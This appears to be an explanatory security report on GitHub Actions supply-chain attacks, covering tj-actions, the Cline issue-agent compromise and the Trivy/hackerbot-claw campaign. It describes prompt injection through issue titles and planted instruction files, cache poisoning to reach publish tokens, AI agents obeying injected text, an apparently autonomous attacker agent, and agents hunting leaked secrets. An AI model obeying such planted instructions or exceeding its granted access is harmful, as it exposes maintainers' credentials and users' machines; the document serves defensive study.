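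The attacker had stolen a token with write access to the changed-files repository. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker used the token to add a malicious commit disguised as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. The attacker added the commit to a genuine pull request (a proposed change) from the bot, and the repository merged the request automatically. The attacker then moved the existing tags to that commit, so even teams that had stayed on an old version for years received the new code. OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-30066* (2025), lists every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 as affected.

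A runner holds a pipeline's tokens in memory while it works. According to GitHub's advisory, which Mondoo's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* reproduces, the malicious script copied the tokens from memory and printed them in the log. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in a March 2025 alert that the printed tokens might be encoded twice, in which case a search of the log for a known key would have found nothing.

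StepSecurity, which sells protection for runners, discovered the attack on 14 March. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* quotes StepSecurity's finding of no evidence that the code sent secrets to an outside server. The code didn't need to do so on public repositories, because it printed the secrets in build logs that anyone could read. Egress control can't prevent this exposure, because a runner has to send its log to GitHub.

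Gil and colleagues say all the tags were replaced at 16:57 UTC that day. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack compromises popular GitHub Action used by over 23000 organizations* says GitHub removed the action at 14:00 on 15 March and a clean version returned eight hours later. The malicious tags were therefore available for about 21 hours. CISA told teams to check pipelines that had run up to noon on 15 March, which would miss the last two hours if BeyondMachines' removal time is correct.

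### The tokens stolen earlier

The attack began with SpotBugs, an open-source tool that finds bugs in Java programs. On 28 November 2024, one of its maintainers was having trouble with a pipeline and gave it a personal access token, which lets a program act as a particular GitHub user. Eight days later, the attacker submitted a pull request to the pipeline's repository. A setting in the pipeline let code from strangers' pull requests access the repository's secrets, and the attacker's code stole the token.

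The attacker then waited three months. On 11 March 2025 they used the token to give their own account access to the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later that account uploaded a malicious pipeline on a new branch and deleted the branch within a second. GitHub had already started the run, which collected all the repository's secrets. One was the token of a maintainer who also worked on reviewdog, a project that makes code-review tools.

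The attacker used that token to move the v1 tag of reviewdog's action-setup to malicious code at 18:42 UTC, and moved it back at 20:31. Meanwhile, a pipeline in the changed-files repository ran another tj-actions component that relied on action-setup. The malicious code stole the token of the bot account with write access to changed-files.

Gil and colleagues traced the theft to the SpotBugs pipeline in an update on 2 April. Early reports had suspected a different route. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* repeats reviewdog's explanation that the attacker had either abused the project's practice of automatically giving contributors write access or hacked an existing contributor's account.

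The first stolen token still worked 95 days after the theft. If the maintainer had created it on the day they added it, with a 90-day expiry, it would have stopped working on 26 February, and the attacker would have needed another way in. The maintainer replaced the token only after GitHub got in touch on 21 March.

### Coinbase, the apparent first target

On 7 March a maintainer at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, added changed-files to a pipeline for agentkit, an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents make cryptocurrency transactions. The attacker resumed work four days later. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been watching which projects used changed-files and waiting for a valuable one.

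At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit's pipeline ran a version of changed-files written to attack it, and the attacker obtained a token with write access to the repository. An outside researcher alerted Coinbase, which removed the pipeline 87 minutes later. Coinbase told Gil and colleagues that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other asset.

Twenty minutes after Coinbase removed the pipeline, the attacker moved all the tags in changed-files. The timing suggests they gave up on stealth once they lost their target, but their motive is unknown. It's odd that someone who had hidden their tracks for months would print stolen secrets where investigators and other thieves could read them.

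### 23,000 users and 218 leaks

SC Media's *Thousands of GitHub repositories secrets exposed by supply chain compromise* opens by saying that more than 23,000 repositories had their secrets leaked. That is the number that used the action. Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing dependencies, counted how many had printed anything. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* gives its results:

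- 5,416 repositories referred to the action.
- 614 ran the affected pipeline during the attack.
- 218 printed secrets in their logs.

The 218 repositories are just under 1% of the 23,000. Endor Labs probably couldn't inspect private repositories, so the true number may be higher, but strangers couldn't read their logs either.

Most of the leaked secrets were tokens that GitHub issues for a single run. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs points out in SC Media UK's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* that an attacker would have to use one before the run ended. This may be why the theft at Coinbase did no damage. But the leaks also included credentials for Amazon's cloud, npm and Docker Hub, a store of packaged software. A single npm publish token can do more harm than hundreds of expired tokens. A project using trusted publishing would have had no such token to leak.

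Gil and colleagues give a much larger figure of nearly 160,000 repositories, but it counts repositories that the attack could have reached. They started from action-setup and traced its users, the users of those users, and so on for three further levels. The attacker controlled action-setup's tag for less than two hours, and most of those repositories' pipelines would not have run in that time.

The maintainer of changed-files revoked the stolen token, added a passkey and reduced permissions. According to SC Media, the project also stopped using personal access tokens. Attacks on runners have continued. SecurityWeek reports that a later campaign, wfx-loot, used thousands of hijacked accounts to run a secret-stealing program in over 1,800 GitHub repositories.

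### Why pinning by hash would have helped

GitHub told SecurityWeek that its own systems showed no sign of compromise and that users should review actions before updating to new versions. This advice is sensible but doesn't fit the attack, because the teams had not chosen to update. The code had changed behind the same version they already had in their settings.

The affected projects could have pinned the action to a commit hash instead of a tag. Altered code has a different hash, so a pinned pipeline would have kept running the original code after the attackers moved the tags. Endor Labs found that some repositories had escaped the compromise for this reason. Many others evidently kept using tags, because attackers moved tags again in the Trivy case a year later.

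Moved tags are also hard to notice. GitHub doesn't record them in the audit log on its free plan. The attacker left few other traces in reviewdog's repository, having put the malicious commits in a fork, a copy that any user can make. GitHub lets people view a fork's commits through the original repository, with a warning that they may belong to a fork. An engineer who copies a hash should therefore check that the commit is part of the project's own history.

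Pinning an action does not pin the other actions it uses. Five other reviewdog actions called action-setup by its v1 tag, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-30154* describes them as compromised "regardless of version or pinning method". The theft from tj-actions relied on the same kind of dependency. Action maintainers therefore have to pin their own dependencies too.

Pins also need updating, or a team never receives security fixes. If a bot updates them and the repository merges its changes automatically, a malicious commit can arrive within hours of its release. A short delay reduces this risk. SecurityWeek reports that Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, now waits three days before proposing an update, much longer than the changed-files attack lasted.

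### How many credentials leak, and how long they work

The SpotBugs maintainer stored the token as a pipeline secret, as GitHub intends, but many people paste theirs directly into public code. GitGuardian's count of new secrets in public commits rose from about 11 million in 2021 to nearly 29 million in 2025. For 2024, GitGuardian counted about 21 million, while GitHub, which sells secret scanning to companies, counted more than 39 million leaked across its service. GitHub's count may include private commits, which GitGuardian's excludes.

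*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 credentials found in public repositories still worked when tested in July 2026, including one from 2009. Truffle Security, which sells the secret scanner TruffleHog, found them by searching an August 2025 copy of 224 million repositories that other people had compiled for training AI models. The copy contained only the latest state of each project's main branch, so the search would have missed any credentials that survived only in older commits.

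Half of the working credentials had been public for at least 784 days. The sample leaves out credentials that owners had already revoked, so this figure doesn't show how long a leaked credential typically keeps working. GitGuardian's retest of secrets from 2022 is a better guide because it followed one group over time, and 64% of those secrets still worked in January 2026. If owners had revoked a constant share of the remaining secrets each year since the middle of 2022, it would take more than five years for half to stop working.

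Truffle Security also found that newer code had a higher rate of working credentials, which rose from 3.72 per million files last changed in 2014 to 11.62 per million last changed in 2025. At least part of this rise is misleading, because owners have had eleven more years to revoke the older credentials.

Since February 2024, GitHub's "push protection" has by default stopped developers from uploading recognised secrets to public repositories, unless they override the block. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halved the leak rate for the types of secret that GitHub recognises. Even so, 199,843 of the working credentials appeared after the change, and 51.8% of the total were of types that GitHub doesn't block by default. These types include 33,343 Google API keys, some of which their owners may have published on purpose to display maps.

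*GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub added an AI detector in October that could catch more types of credentials. The detector can't help with credentials that are already public. GitHub notifies many companies when it finds a token they issued, but it doesn't require them to revoke it.

Some of the leaked keys could still let a thief repeat the tj-actions attack. GitGuardian found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked in September 2026. GitHub Apps are programs with their own access to repositories, and some of the keys gave administrator access, according to *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026).

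### How quickly strangers try them

Researchers measure the speed of abuse by planting credentials that raise an alert when someone uses them. In 2020 Comparitech, a site that reviews security products, planted Amazon cloud keys on GitHub and recorded the first abuse within a minute, according to the title of *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* describes a later test in which the security company Cybenari recorded the first use after 127 seconds on GitHub, 119 on PyPI and 60 on npm.

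The newest test found a slower response. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, which is building a monitor for repository settings, put Amazon keys in 75 private repositories and made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The earliest contact came after six minutes. The test's author, who posts as peternovakdev, said in a forum comment that most first contacts came at around eight minutes. A private repository that becomes public may take longer than a new commit to appear in the feeds thieves watch, so the difference doesn't show that thieves have become slower.

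"Use" also covers more than theft. The most active visitor in the Codatus test only checked whose account each key belonged to. That visitor could have been a thief sorting keys for later or a researcher counting them, but the owner can't safely assume it was a researcher.

Attackers' automated tools can now use a stolen key as well as check that it works. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets and used them to enter companies' cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, reports that in one case an agent was taking data from a company's store of keys and passwords five minutes after it began searching. When some of its requests failed because they used the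 wrong version of the service, the agent corrected them in about 28 seconds.

The five minutes began when the search started, not when the secret leaked. The secret may have been public for years by then, so the five minutes don't show how much time the company had to revoke it.

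## An issue-sorting agent and the release tokens of Cline, 2026

Anyone with a GitHub account could start an attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs, whereas the tj-actions attacker first needed a stolen token. From 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, a Claude agent read every new issue (a bug report or request) in Cline's GitHub repository, and it could run commands on the runner. An outsider could use a carefully worded issue title to take control of the agent and work towards the tokens that Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February, somebody used one of those tokens to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

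Most of the public evidence comes from *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan's disclosure of the flaw, and from Cline's *Post-mortem*. Neither Khan nor Cline has identified the person who used the token.

### An agent that anyone could start

Popular open-source projects receive more issues than their maintainers can easily read, so Cline had an agent sort its issues and write the first reply. The agent ran in GitHub Actions through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for using its coding agent in a pipeline. By default, the component runs only for people with write access to the repository. Cline turned that check off so that strangers' issues would start the agent. It also gave the agent tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages, and it copied each issue's title directly into the prompt.

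Cline could have known this was risky. Seventeen days before Cline added the agent, Aikido Security published *PromptPwnd*, in which Daelman called the same setting extremely dangerous.

Khan tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's repository. The test issue's title imitated a tool error and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address seemed to belong to Cline but led to a commit in a fork, as in the reviewdog attack. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were. The package's install script then ran before the model could read it.

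The sorting job had little worth stealing. Its GitHub token could edit issues but only read the code, and its only other secret was Cline's paid API key for Claude. An engineer who reviewed only this job could reasonably have concluded that a hijacked agent would do no more than spend some of Cline's money and post a few silly replies.

### From the sorting job to the release job

The issue-sorting job was more dangerous than it looked because it shared a build cache with the job that published releases. To avoid downloading the same packages repeatedly, GitHub Actions lets a job save files under a name, called a key, for later jobs to restore. Jobs on a repository's main branch share one cache, and at the time any job on that branch could write to it, even if its settings didn't include caching.

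Cline's sorting job ran on the main branch, as did the job that built and published a test version of Cline each night, known as the nightly release. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could save altered files under a key that the nightly job would look for, a technique called cache poisoning.

Jobs cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the sorting job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache grows beyond 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine files, then save altered ones under the same keys. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub made these deletions only once every 24 hours. After that date it made them immediately, and Khan found that an attacker could replace the files within minutes, in one run of the sorting job.

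The nightly job calculated its key from the file that lists the exact version of every package, so it would reuse saved files only if that list had not changed. This apparent safeguard checked only the list, so altered files saved under the right key would pass.

The nightly job, which ran at about 2:00 UTC, would restore the attacker's files and run their code while holding the publish tokens, so a stranger who opened an issue in the evening might have had the tokens by morning. Khan's test covers only the first step, in which the agent installs the package, but Khan had used cache poisoning against other projects. In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024), Khan showed that the method could reach the keys for publishing the website of Angular, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. Khan advised never running untrusted code on the main branch if any other job uses the cache. A maintainer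 who refused to run strangers' code could still break this rule by running an agent, because the agent may fetch the code itself.

### Why nightly tokens could publish production releases

Cline's production release job did not use the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. Neither precaution would have stopped a thief who had the nightly tokens, because those tokens could also publish production versions.

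Cline distributed its code editor extension through two stores, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and the independent Open VSX. Both tie a token to a publisher, not to a single extension. Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same identity, so a token for one also worked for the other. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package.

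Cline's pipeline required the maintainer's approval, but a thief with a copy of the token could send a release straight to the store from any computer. The store would have no way to detect that the approval step had been skipped.

Khan recommended giving nightly releases their own package name and publisher account. The nightly tokens could then have published only test versions, which fewer people install.

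### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting form and by email. Khan wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. Khan received only an automatic ticket number in response. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

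By then, someone else had found the flaw. Bargury (2026) reconstructed the events in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* from a public archive of GitHub activity, with help from an AI investigation tool. On 28 January, an account called "glthub-actions", with an "l" where "github" has an "i", opened an issue in Cline's repository. The issue's title closely followed the wording of Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

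The stranger probably got the idea from Khan's copy of the repository, which was public, so anyone could read the test issues that Khan had opened there on 2 January. The idea cannot have come from Khan's post, which appeared 12 days after the stranger's attempt. Khan would have been wiser to test in a private repository, but Cline had received the report almost four weeks before the attempt.

Khan also noticed that several of Cline's nightly jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched those that Khan's published cache-poisoning tool can cause.

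### The token that Cline failed to revoke

After the disclosure, Cline began to rotate its tokens. It replaced the ones for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. An engineer then checked npm's token page for the organisation, which did not list the exposed token or any other active token.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working Cline tokens for npm and Open VSX. Khan forwarded the email to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token issued earlier, and that it had checked all releases since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. That was true, but someone could still have been holding a stolen token they had not yet used.

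Unlike the many owners who never revoke leaked tokens, Cline tried to, but a page that did not list the token misled it. If Cline had then sent npm a harmless request using the old token, npm would have accepted the request, and Cline would have discovered its mistake six days before anyone exploited it.

### The release of 17 February

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, an unknown person used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The person had changed the version number and added an install script that downloaded OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Cline compared the program itself with the previous version and found no differences.

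StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). The release had come from a user account instead of Cline's pipeline and lacked the signed record of origin that npm attaches to pipeline releases. Cline published a clean version at 19:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 19:30, which warns users against installing it but doesn't remove it.

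npm recorded about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Usual installs of Cline by people and automated systems would therefore produce about as many downloads as npm recorded. The download count doesn't show how many computers ended up with OpenClaw, since one pipeline may download a package many times a day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

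Likhith and Plate disagree about how dangerous the release was. Likhith describes OpenClaw as an ideal foothold because it runs a permanent background service that can carry out commands, and older versions had a serious flaw that let outsiders take control of it. Plate considers the release closer to a prank. Plate's view fits the facts better, because the install script did not set up or start the background service, and it fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, which should have included the fix.

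Still, the harm was low only because of what the unknown person chose to install. The same release could have copied passwords and tokens from every machine that installed it. A malicious release published with the extension-store tokens would have reached far more people, because many code editors update extensions automatically. Cline checked every extension release from the period and traced each one to an authorised run of its pipeline.

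### What is known about the theft

Cline has established that its npm token was exposed and still worked on 17 February, and that somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0. It has also confirmed that the sorting agent could have led an attacker to the token. It has not published evidence that the token was stolen this way, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the method of theft is unconfirmed. The Hacker News overstates the evidence by describing Khan's attack chain as exactly what happened.

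However, the circumstantial evidence is good. A stranger tried Khan's technique on the real repository on 28 January, and the nightly jobs showed signs of tampering within days. On 10 February, somebody correctly claimed to hold a working npm token when Cline believed there were none.

The evidence is incomplete. Khan explains that the nightly jobs would fail in this way if the planted files were faulty or didn't suit the runner, so the failures suggest that someone poisoned the cache but don't show that any tokens were stolen. Bargury dates the theft to the moment the stranger opened the issue, but in Khan's attack chain the tokens would be stolen only when a nightly job next ran. No public evidence connects the account from January with the person who published the release in February, and anyone could have exploited the flaw during the 50 days it was open.

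Bargury concludes with high confidence that the account's owner was a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws for rewards. The account had also attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters, and the February release installed nothing malicious. The conclusion is plausible, though bounty programmes don't normally allow hunters to install software on thousands of strangers' machines, and a prankster might have behaved the same way.

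### What Cline changed

Cline removed its AI sorting jobs and said that any replacement would have read-only access and no command line. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. After rotating a token, it now tests the old one to confirm that it no longer works. It is setting up a formal process, with deadlines, for handling security reports and has asked outside firms to inspect its pipelines.

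Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. It had set this up before the attack but had not turned off publishing with ordinary tokens, so an attacker could still publish with the old token. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting token publishing once trusted publishing works. Likhith reports that all earlier genuine releases had used trusted publishing, but that may be too strong, because Khan found an npm token in the nightly job in early February.

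Turning off token publishing would have blocked the release of 17 February, when the person responsible probably had only a stolen token. It wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker who has just poisoned the cache. Their code would run inside the real release job, where it could presumably obtain the pipeline's short-lived proof of identity and publish immediately. The release would then carry a valid record of origin and show neither of StepSecurity's two warning signs. Cline's decision to keep the cache out of its release jobs addresses this problem.

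### Other projects with the same weakness

Cline's set-up let an attacker reach an unusual amount, but many projects let strangers' text into an AI job. Daelman found the pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies and in the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a private copy of that repository, an issue with planted instructions got the agent to post its tokens publicly. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

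The widest survey is *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), by Wang, Hou and colleagues. They built a program that traces text from issues, comments and pull requests through a workflow (the file that defines an automated job) and ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI. They confirmed 496 exploitable cases, and in 86.5% of them the attacker could inject text through the title or body of an issue. They judged whether cases were exploitable by reviewing the workflows, and didn't measure how often a model would follow the attacker's instructions.

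A project's choice of component made a great difference. The table compares four common components, using the team's counts. The rates are approximate because a workflow can use more than one.

| Component | Workflows using it | Exploitable cases | Cases per 100 workflows | Checks who triggered it by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49 | No |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13 | No |
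| OpenAI Codex Action | 492 | 14 | 3 | Yes |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 | Yes |

Claude Code Action was by far the most widely used of the four and had the lowest rate, probably because most projects leave its default check on. Cline was one of the few that had turned it off. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI components and found that only 21 offered any control over who could trigger them.

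AI Inference accounted for most of the cases, but many of these were less serious than Cline's. It returns text and isn't a full agent, so the danger arises when a later script uses that text without checking it. A stranger might be able to relabel issues or post comments, and in some workflows could run a command.

Khan's difficulty in reaching Cline was also common. The team prioritised 187 previously unknown cases for disclosure, but 102 of them were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. It formally reported the other 85. By the time it published, it had heard back about 26, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those.

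Real attacks appear to be much rarer than vulnerable workflows. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, more than half of them aimed at the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run pipelines. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed the best-known case, the attack on Cline, in which a stranger put visible instructions in an issue's title.

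Newer models may be less likely to follow instructions planted in an issue. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in live GitHub workflows and found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all the instructions planted in the text of issues and pull requests. This is only moderately reassuring, because the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them too, while Opus 4.5, from the same generation, installed Khan's package every time. *GitInject* also ran each attack only five times, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 43%.

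Attacks that used settings files were more successful. Coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the repository, and a stranger can add one to a pull request. If the workflow loads the proposed code before the agent starts, the agent may treat the stranger's file as instructions from the project's owner. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instructions in both attacks that used such a file, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed neither. In one of these attacks, the file included a statement that another team reviewed a certain kind of security code, and a Claude reviewer ignored a flaw it had caught when the file was absent.

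### What Anthropic and GitHub have changed

Since March 2026, if a project lets strangers trigger the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code Action has removed several kinds of credential from the environment of any command the agent runs, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.77*. These include the keys for Anthropic and for cloud services, and GitHub's runtime tokens. The runtime tokens matter here because a job uses them to write to the cache, as Khan explains in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*. Commands keep the job's ordinary GitHub token because many scripts need it.

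Microsoft (2026) soon found that the protection covered the commands the agent ran but not its tool for reading files, which could still retrieve the Anthropic key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes further flaws in the component and reports that attackers had exploited some variants before they became public.

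Microsoft recommends a broader version of the "lethal trifecta" rule that treats the ability to change things as just as dangerous as the ability to send data out. Cline's agent broke this rule. But a team applying it to the sorting job could easily have listed the Anthropic key as the job's only secret and overlooked the cache, which contained no secrets but gave an attacker a way to reach three.

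GitHub closed that route in June. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that if someone outside the project can trigger a job on the main branch, that job can now read the shared cache but not write to it. Opening an issue is such a trigger, so under this rule Cline's sorting job could not have planted files for the nightly job. The change applies to every repository automatically and came two years after Khan's first warning about the cache. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub also lets administrators set policies on who may trigger workflows.

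Jobs that start only on trusted events, such as a maintainer's change to the code, can still write to the cache. If one of these jobs installs a package that an attacker has tampered with, the attacker can poison the cache without using an agent or an issue.

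## From the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM: stolen tokens reused, 2026

GitHub's June change to the cache closed one route from a stranger's issue to a project's publish tokens. Attackers can reach tokens more directly by getting their own code to run in a job that already holds them. In February 2026 an attacker did this to Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. In March a group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy that stole tokens from the pipelines that ran it. One of those tokens apparently let the group publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models.

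### A workflow that ran strangers' code

Projects on GitHub often test a proposed change automatically before a maintainer reads it. GitHub has two triggers for such jobs. According to the security company Plerion (2026), the ordinary trigger lets the job read the repository but gives it no secrets, while "pull_request_target" gives it the project's secrets and permission to change the repository. GitHub intended the second trigger for chores such as labelling proposed changes, which don't require running anyone's code. If a job with this trigger fetches the proposed code and runs it, that code can take the secrets. This can happen before a maintainer accepts the change, because the job can start as soon as a stranger submits it. The tj-actions attack had begun with a similar mistake at SpotBugs.

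Trivy had contained such a job since October 2025, according to Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*. The job checked whether a change altered how other programs could use Trivy. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that the company's scanner detected the flaw on 29 November, but doesn't say whether anyone told Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy.

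At 00:18 UTC on 27 February, an account called MegaGame10418 opened a pull request that altered one of the job's set-up steps. The job ran the altered step, which copied secrets from the runner's memory and sent them to an outside address. The account closed the pull request about a minute after opening it. Boost Security thinks the attacker had the token within ten minutes.

The token belonged to aqua-bot, Aqua Security's account for automated work. In *20 Days Later*, Proulx (2026) found the token in at least 33 workflows and concluded from its later use that it could change repositories across the organisation. The job that leaked the token only had to compare two versions of some code.

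The attacker also published two malicious versions of Trivy's code editor extension. Robert describes how these started five AI coding agents on a developer's machine with few or no permission checks, and prompted them to collect tokens and send them out. In the second version, the attacker told the agents to upload what they found to a new GitHub repository. No public repository with the expected name has been found, so the extension may have stolen nothing, but nobody has published the number of installations.

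### Who took the first token

The earlier pull request from MegaGame10418 explains the theft much better than the one from hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that presented itself as an AI agent and that many reports blame. The maintainers' audit logs, which Robert reproduces, show that somebody began misusing the token at 12:01 on 27 February. Hackerbot-claw did not open a pull request on Trivy until 03:17 the next day.

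The same person may have controlled both accounts, though this is unproven. A Trivy maintainer suspects a single operator because the logs showed matching countries, client software and tokens. The matching token is weak evidence, since two thieves who exploited the same job would hold the same token. The matching country and client software are stronger evidence, but many people could share a country and use the same common program. MegaGame10418 had also practised on New Relic's test repository in January, as had the account that attacked Cline.

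### Was hackerbot-claw an AI agent?

The account's profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and included a request for cryptocurrency. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the account claimed to use an index of 47 kinds of workflow flaw. Pillar Security (2026) found that the profile page updated itself with the results of each attack.

The attacks are better evidence than the profile, which anyone could write, or the page updates, which an ordinary script could make. The account used a different method on almost every project. Against awesome-go, a popular list of software written in the Go language, it revised its attack over six attempts in 18 hours, and only the last two worked. This looks like a language model adapting to errors, although a person with a few scripts could have done the same.

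Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous" and counts 14 pull requests in about 37 hours, a pace that a person could also manage. Upwind, in *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, calls it fully autonomous and suspects that a security tester built it. Nobody has published a record of the model's own actions, which would show how much a person directed it. The account probably used an AI agent, but the evidence falls well short of showing that the agent stole Trivy's token on its own.

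The table shows what Sharma found at each project.

| Project | Where the attacker put the instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A script that checks quality | Code ran and stole a token with write access |
| Akri | A script that updates version numbers | Code ran |
| Trivy | A set-up step | Code ran in a job that exposed aqua-bot's token |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A branch name | Code probably ran |
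| Datadog's iac-scanner | File names | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | A branch name | Code partly ran but failed to decode |
| Ambient Code's platform | An AI reviewer's instruction file | The reviewer refused twice |

Sharma's post gives three different counts of successful attacks: at least four, five, and at least six. Cohen counts three confirmed cases, the first three in the table. The larger figures include projects where a step took minutes longer than it should have, which suggests but doesn't prove that code ran.

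Ambient Code had turned off the same permission check that Cline had, so a stranger's pull request could start its Claude reviewer. The attacker replaced the reviewer's instruction file with one telling it to change the project and post a fake approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers. Sharma calls the refusal the only defence that held, but the workflow had also limited the reviewer's command line to reading and commenting. If the model had obeyed, it could probably have posted the fake approval but not changed the code.

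This campaign was a good case for egress control because each attack that ran code tried to contact the same unfamiliar domain. Sharma's employer, StepSecurity, sells egress control.

### What incomplete rotation means

On 1 March the attacker deleted years of Trivy releases, made the repository private and replaced it with an empty one. Aqua Security disclosed the incident that day, restored the repository and rotated its credentials. But Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that some of the credentials available to the attacker still worked afterwards.

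The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), suggests how this could have happened. Aqua Security revoked its tokens over a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements for those already revoked.

Suppose a thief has a GitHub token that can edit the tea shop's release pipeline. The engineers replace the payment token first and store the new one in the pipeline. GitHub won't display a stored secret, but the pipeline can use it, so the thief edits the pipeline to send out the new token. When the engineers then revoke the GitHub token, they have replaced every token on their list, but the thief has a working payment token.

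The public evidence gives this sequence for Trivy:

| Time (UTC) | Event | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:19 | A pull request runs the attacker's code | The original aqua-bot token |
| 28 February, 03:47 | hackerbot-claw changes Trivy's front page and claims to have revoked the token | The original token, at least until then |
| 28 February, about 06:08 | Aqua Security's scheduled jobs start to fail | Apparently not the token stored for those jobs |
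| 1 March, 00:14 | The attacker deletes Trivy's releases | A stolen credential |
| 1 March, 18:06 | The scheduled jobs succeed again | The replacement token |
| 19 March, 17:43 | TeamPCP acts as aqua-bot | A surviving or newly stolen credential |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | The attacker publishes more malicious images | Access to Docker Hub |

Proulx takes the failed jobs as a sign that Aqua Security had rotated the token on 28 February. The failures would also fit hackerbot-claw's claim that it had revoked the token. Either way, the deletions 18 hours later are hard to explain, because the maintainers attribute them to the stolen token. The attacker may have had a second credential by then, or Aqua Security may have changed the stored copy while the old token still worked. Neither Aqua Security nor Proulx has identified the credential that TeamPCP used on 19 March.

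Hirschberg (2026), in *When Your Friend's House Burns Down Twice*, recommends revoking the old credentials before issuing new ones and accepting that some services will stop in between. Hirschberg helps run a rival scanner, Kubescape, and writes sympathetically about how hard this is. Aqua Security used one token in 33 workflows, so revoking it would have interrupted much of the company's automation. Tokens that each serve a single job are much easier to revoke quickly.

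An incomplete rotation still takes some access away from the thief, so Hirschberg goes too far in calling it worse than none. But it can make a team stop looking. Almost three weeks passed between the disclosure and the second attack.

### The malicious Trivy of 19 March

TeamPCP attacked through Trivy's release pipeline and through the GitHub actions that run Trivy in other projects' pipelines.

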